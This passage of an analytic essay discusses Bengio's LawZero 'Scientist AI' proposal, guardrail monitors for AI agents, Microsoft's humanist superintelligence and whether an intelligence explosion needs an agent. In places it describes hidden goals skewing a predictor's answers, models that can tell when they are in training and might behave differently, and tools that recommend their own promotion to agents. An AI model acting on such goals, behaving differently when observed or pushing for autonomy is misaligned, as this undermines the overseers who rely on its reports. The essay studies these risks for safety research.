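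The system would keep no memory from one question to the next and would always give the same answer to the same question, so it could not follow a plan across several conversations. Users could avoid self-fulfilling forecasts by asking what would happen if nobody saw the answer. In the petrol example, the system would then estimate the chance of a shortage without the panic.

A perfect Scientist AI could not choose its answers for their effects, because the data and the rule for weighting theories allow only one correct probability for each question. A real network will only come close to that probability, so a hidden goal could still shift its answers within the margin of error.

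Bengio and colleagues suggest using the Scientist AI to help scientists and as a guardrail on other AI. When an agent proposes an action, the Scientist AI would estimate how likely it is to cause harm, taking into account every plausible reading of the safety rules, and the action would go ahead only if the risk was low enough. A proposal to hide charges from a billing dashboard would probably be blocked. The limit has to be very strict for an agent that takes many actions. If an agent takes 10,000 actions a day and each has just under a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing harm, it would cause harm about once a day on average.

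### What LawZero has published

Bengio launched the non-profit LawZero in June 2025 to develop the idea. TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans* reports that it started with $30 million and more than a dozen researchers.

Its main result so far is a mathematical argument from July 2026. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) examine how likely training is to produce a dangerous system by accident. Their main safeguard, which they call consequence invariance, is that training must never reward the system (the "Predictor") for what happens after people use its answers. The Predictor learns from a fixed set of data, so it would gain nothing in training if its answers later made the world easier to predict. The training of ordinary chatbots breaks this rule. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist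 AI* argues that training a model to please people in effect trains it to "care" about the consequences of its outputs.

The central theorem puts a limit on the risk:

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

If all possible Predictors are grouped by their score on the training objective, R is the largest share of dangerous ones in any group. C is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. If R is one in a billion and C is a thousand, the risk is at most one in a million.

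Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny because serious harm would require many wrong answers that fit together. Suppose a plot succeeds only if the Predictor underestimates the danger on twenty questions, and the chance of it doing so is one in ten for each. If the errors are independent, all twenty occur together once in 10²⁰ cases. But a hidden goal would cause all of the errors, so they would be far from independent. The researchers reply that Predictors with such a goal are also rare at every level of performance, and that nothing in training favours them.

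The theorem doesn't show whether that is true, because it combines R and C without measuring them. I find the argument about C fairly persuasive, because rewarding a system for real-world outcomes is an obvious way to give it goals. R is more doubtful. To predict people who scheme, a Predictor has to work out what a schemer would do, and nobody knows how often a network that can do this very well would also start scheming.

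LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes its result as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee. The result doesn't cover deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes or agents that people build on top of the Predictor. The paper lists requirements for separating facts from claims in the training data but doesn't supply a finished method. LawZero has proposed experiments to test the assumptions.

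LawZero's researchers have also run experiments on existing models. In one, they disturbed a model's internal activity while it was processing one sentence, then asked it to identify the sentence. Models from the Llama, Olmo and Qwen families could do this, often with perfect accuracy. They could also learn to distinguish two kinds of disturbance, one of which developers have used in training. A model might therefore be able to notice that it is in training and behave differently. This adds to the worry about ordinary models, but it isn't evidence that a Scientist AI would work.

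Bengio has since told CBS News (*"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*) that the Hugging Face attack made him expect trouble sooner and that LawZero has turned to goals it can reach earlier. LawZero wants to show that developers can train AI without almost systematically teaching it to cheat. The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* reports that the immediate aim is a guardrail that companies could attach to their existing models.

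In the CBS interview, Bengio compared today's AI to drivers who slow down only where they know there are speed detectors. He would prefer drivers who believe that God is always watching. Those drivers still want to reach their destination, so the comparison describes a well-behaved agent rather than a machine without goals. The analogy may only be a loose one, but LawZero says it is now researching agentic extensions of the Predictor.

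### From answers to actions

The most direct objection is that anyone can turn a question-answerer into an agent by putting it in a loop, as Bengio and colleagues acknowledged in 2025. In the cloud example, a user might ask, "Which command would a skilled administrator type next to cut this bill?" A short program could run the command, add the result to the question and ask again, thousands of times a day. With a goal from the question and a memory from the growing record, the combined system is an agent, even though the question-answerer alone is not.

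Such an agent could also be dangerous in the way the convergence thesis predicts. If the most effective plan includes getting a password, an accurate forecast of what an effective administrator would do may include getting it. *Tools want to become agents* adds that a tool might recommend the loop itself. A good plan makes efficient use of everything the tool's owner has, including a very capable AI, so the best advice might be to put the AI in charge.

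Bengio and colleagues propose using a second copy of the Scientist AI to check questions and answers for danger, though they admit that technical measures would not be enough without laws and treaties. The checks would help against careless users, but someone who stole the system could remove them and would then have the kind of obedient machine that could make a coup possible.

### Whether agents are better

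Branwen makes a different argument, that agents will outperform tools even at thinking. An agent is better at getting things done because it doesn't have to wait for a person. But the skill of choosing good actions also helps a system learn, just as a student who can do experiments usually learns more than one who can only read somebody else's notes. An agent can choose which data to study, how long to work on a problem, when to look something up and which experiment to run.

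Language models are partial evidence against Branwen's argument, because they acquired most of their knowledge by predicting fixed text. The results of later training have supported it. TIME's *The Most-Cited Computer Scientist Plans to Make AI More Trustworthy* reports that the best score on a test of real software problems rose from 2 per cent at the beginning of 2024 to 71.7 per cent in December, and links such gains to rewarding models for sequences of actions that solve a problem. Developers also changed other things about their models that year, so rewards may not explain the whole rise.

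Bengio told TIME that the supposed need for agents is a false choice, and his 2025 paper explains how a system without goals could help choose experiments. Suppose two theories are equally likely. An experiment that would have the same result under both would not help distinguish them. One that would be positive nine times in ten under the first theory, and one time in ten under the second, would provide about 0.53 bits of information on average, out of the one bit needed to settle the question. The system could suggest experiments expected to provide a lot of information, and people could carry them out.

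This answers part of Branwen's argument, but it also brings back a mild form of the goal-directedness that the design removes, because the system chooses experiments for the information they are likely to produce. Bengio and colleagues recognize that such a system might suggest tampering with the source of the information, and would rule out such suggestions in advance.

TRT World quotes Bengio as saying that a guardrail must be "at least as smart" as the agent it monitors. If Branwen is right that agents learn faster than predictors, a guardrail that was adequate one year could be too weak the next. LawZero could avoid this by building its guardrail from the same leading models that companies turn into agents, but those models have learned from people's writing and from rewards, which is what the Scientist AI was supposed to avoid.

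### What buyers want

Companies also build agents because agents sell. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, argues that users want agents, and that training AI to be more effective tends to make it more driven anyway. One reason for the demand is that approving every step is slow. If a job takes 2,000 steps and a person needs fifteen seconds to approve each one, the approvals alone take more than eight hours.

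Evidence on the use of agents in 2026 only partly supports this. Anthropic's researchers still use AI mainly as an assistant, and Naam's figures suggest that models at Google and OpenAI are reliable only on short tasks. So even people keen on agents still check the agents' work. But they may do this because agents make mistakes, not because they prefer tools. If so, they will check less as agents improve. AI companies are also unusual customers, and a hospital or a bank might be more cautious.

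Other researchers are building the opposite of Bengio's design under nearly the same name. Vector Institute's *The AI Scientist* (2026) describes a system that carries out the whole research process by itself, from first idea to written paper. One of the system's papers passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine learning conference.

Infobae's *Uno de los ‘padrinos de la IA’ afirma haber hallado una solución* (2026) reports that Bengio sees most leading laboratories continuing with agents rather than adopting his approach, because they are under pressure to make money quickly and cut costs. The 2025 paper concludes that only global coordination can end the race, and expresses hope that governments will find it easier to agree on limits if they can get most of the benefits of AI without agents. That hope is reasonable for medicine or climate research but less convincing for office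 work, where employers benefit mostly from not needing a person.

### Microsoft's humanist superintelligence

In November 2025 Microsoft announced a superintelligence team that would accept some limits of this kind. Mustafa Suleyman, who heads the company's AI division, calls the aim "humanist superintelligence" and told Albergotti that accelerating at all costs would be "a crazy suicide mission". *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge* (Albergotti, 2025) reports that the company will put human control ahead of maximum capability.

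In *Toward Humanist Superintelligence*, Suleyman (2025) argues for superintelligence in particular domains. He contrasts this with a system that endlessly improves itself "for whatever purpose it might eventually arrive at", and says that AI must remain subordinate to humanity forever. He also rejects open-ended autonomy, according to *Microsoft Charts Ambitious AI Vision Beyond OpenAI* (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East).

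Microsoft would limit the range of a system's abilities and its freedom to act, whereas Bengio would remove its goals. A medical system of Microsoft's kind could still plan, order tests and pursue a patient's recovery. Microsoft's approach is close to Aguirre's proposal not to combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence in one machine, and Jebari and Lundborg's argument gives some reason to think it would work. But a system that is superhuman only at medicine isn't a superintelligence in the usual sense. If Microsoft kept to one domain at a time, it would avoid the problem of building a general superintelligence without agency, which may be sensible.

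The company would also have to keep to the limit while competitors sold more general systems. Suleyman (2025), in *MAI's Superintelligence Team is built to pursue a bold new vision*, defines humanist superintelligence as AI that remains "controllable, aligned, and firmly in service". That definition describes what the company hopes to achieve, and a company with a fully general agent could use it too.

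### Whether an intelligence explosion needs an agent

An intelligence explosion requires better AI to produce more AI research, but the growth model doesn't specify who decides what to research. People still choose the research direction at Anthropic, yet METR's assessment suggests that AI is already speeding up the work. The feedback loop can therefore start without an AI that wants to improve itself or even one that directs the research.

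Drexler had expected something like this. He argued that AI services can automate the tasks involved in developing AI, so AI could improve recursively across many separate systems and the people who use them. One service might suggest a change to an algorithm, a second might write the code, and a third might test the result. Each round would produce better services for the next, without any service redesigning itself as Good's ultraintelligent machine would.

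People would eventually limit the speed of progress. Suppose an improvement takes a hundred days, and people spend ten of them deciding what to try and judging the results. If tools reduce the other ninety days to nothing, progress becomes ten times as fast. It can't go any faster unless people decide more quickly or hand their decisions over to the AI. Even so, ten years of progress would take one, which might be more than governments could cope with.

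Continued acceleration would require machines to take over the ten days as well. They would have to pick a line of research, notice if it was failing and try another, choosing each step because they expected it to lead to better AI. That is goal-directed behavior, and if nobody approved the steps, it would also be highly autonomous. A pipeline of services could do this instead of a single agent, but the pipeline as a whole would then be pursuing a goal. Recursive self-improvement in the strict sense therefore seems to need an agent of some kind. It doesn't need a conscious will or a goal that nobody intended, since the company could assign the goal of building better AI.

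A feedback loop that used only tools could also end up producing an agent. Each round involves training new models, and the people in charge would have commercial reasons to reward those models for completing long tasks. Even Bengio and colleagues suggest using the Scientist AI to help people find out whether a safe superintelligent agent is possible, because humanity might need one to defend itself against an agent somebody else had built.
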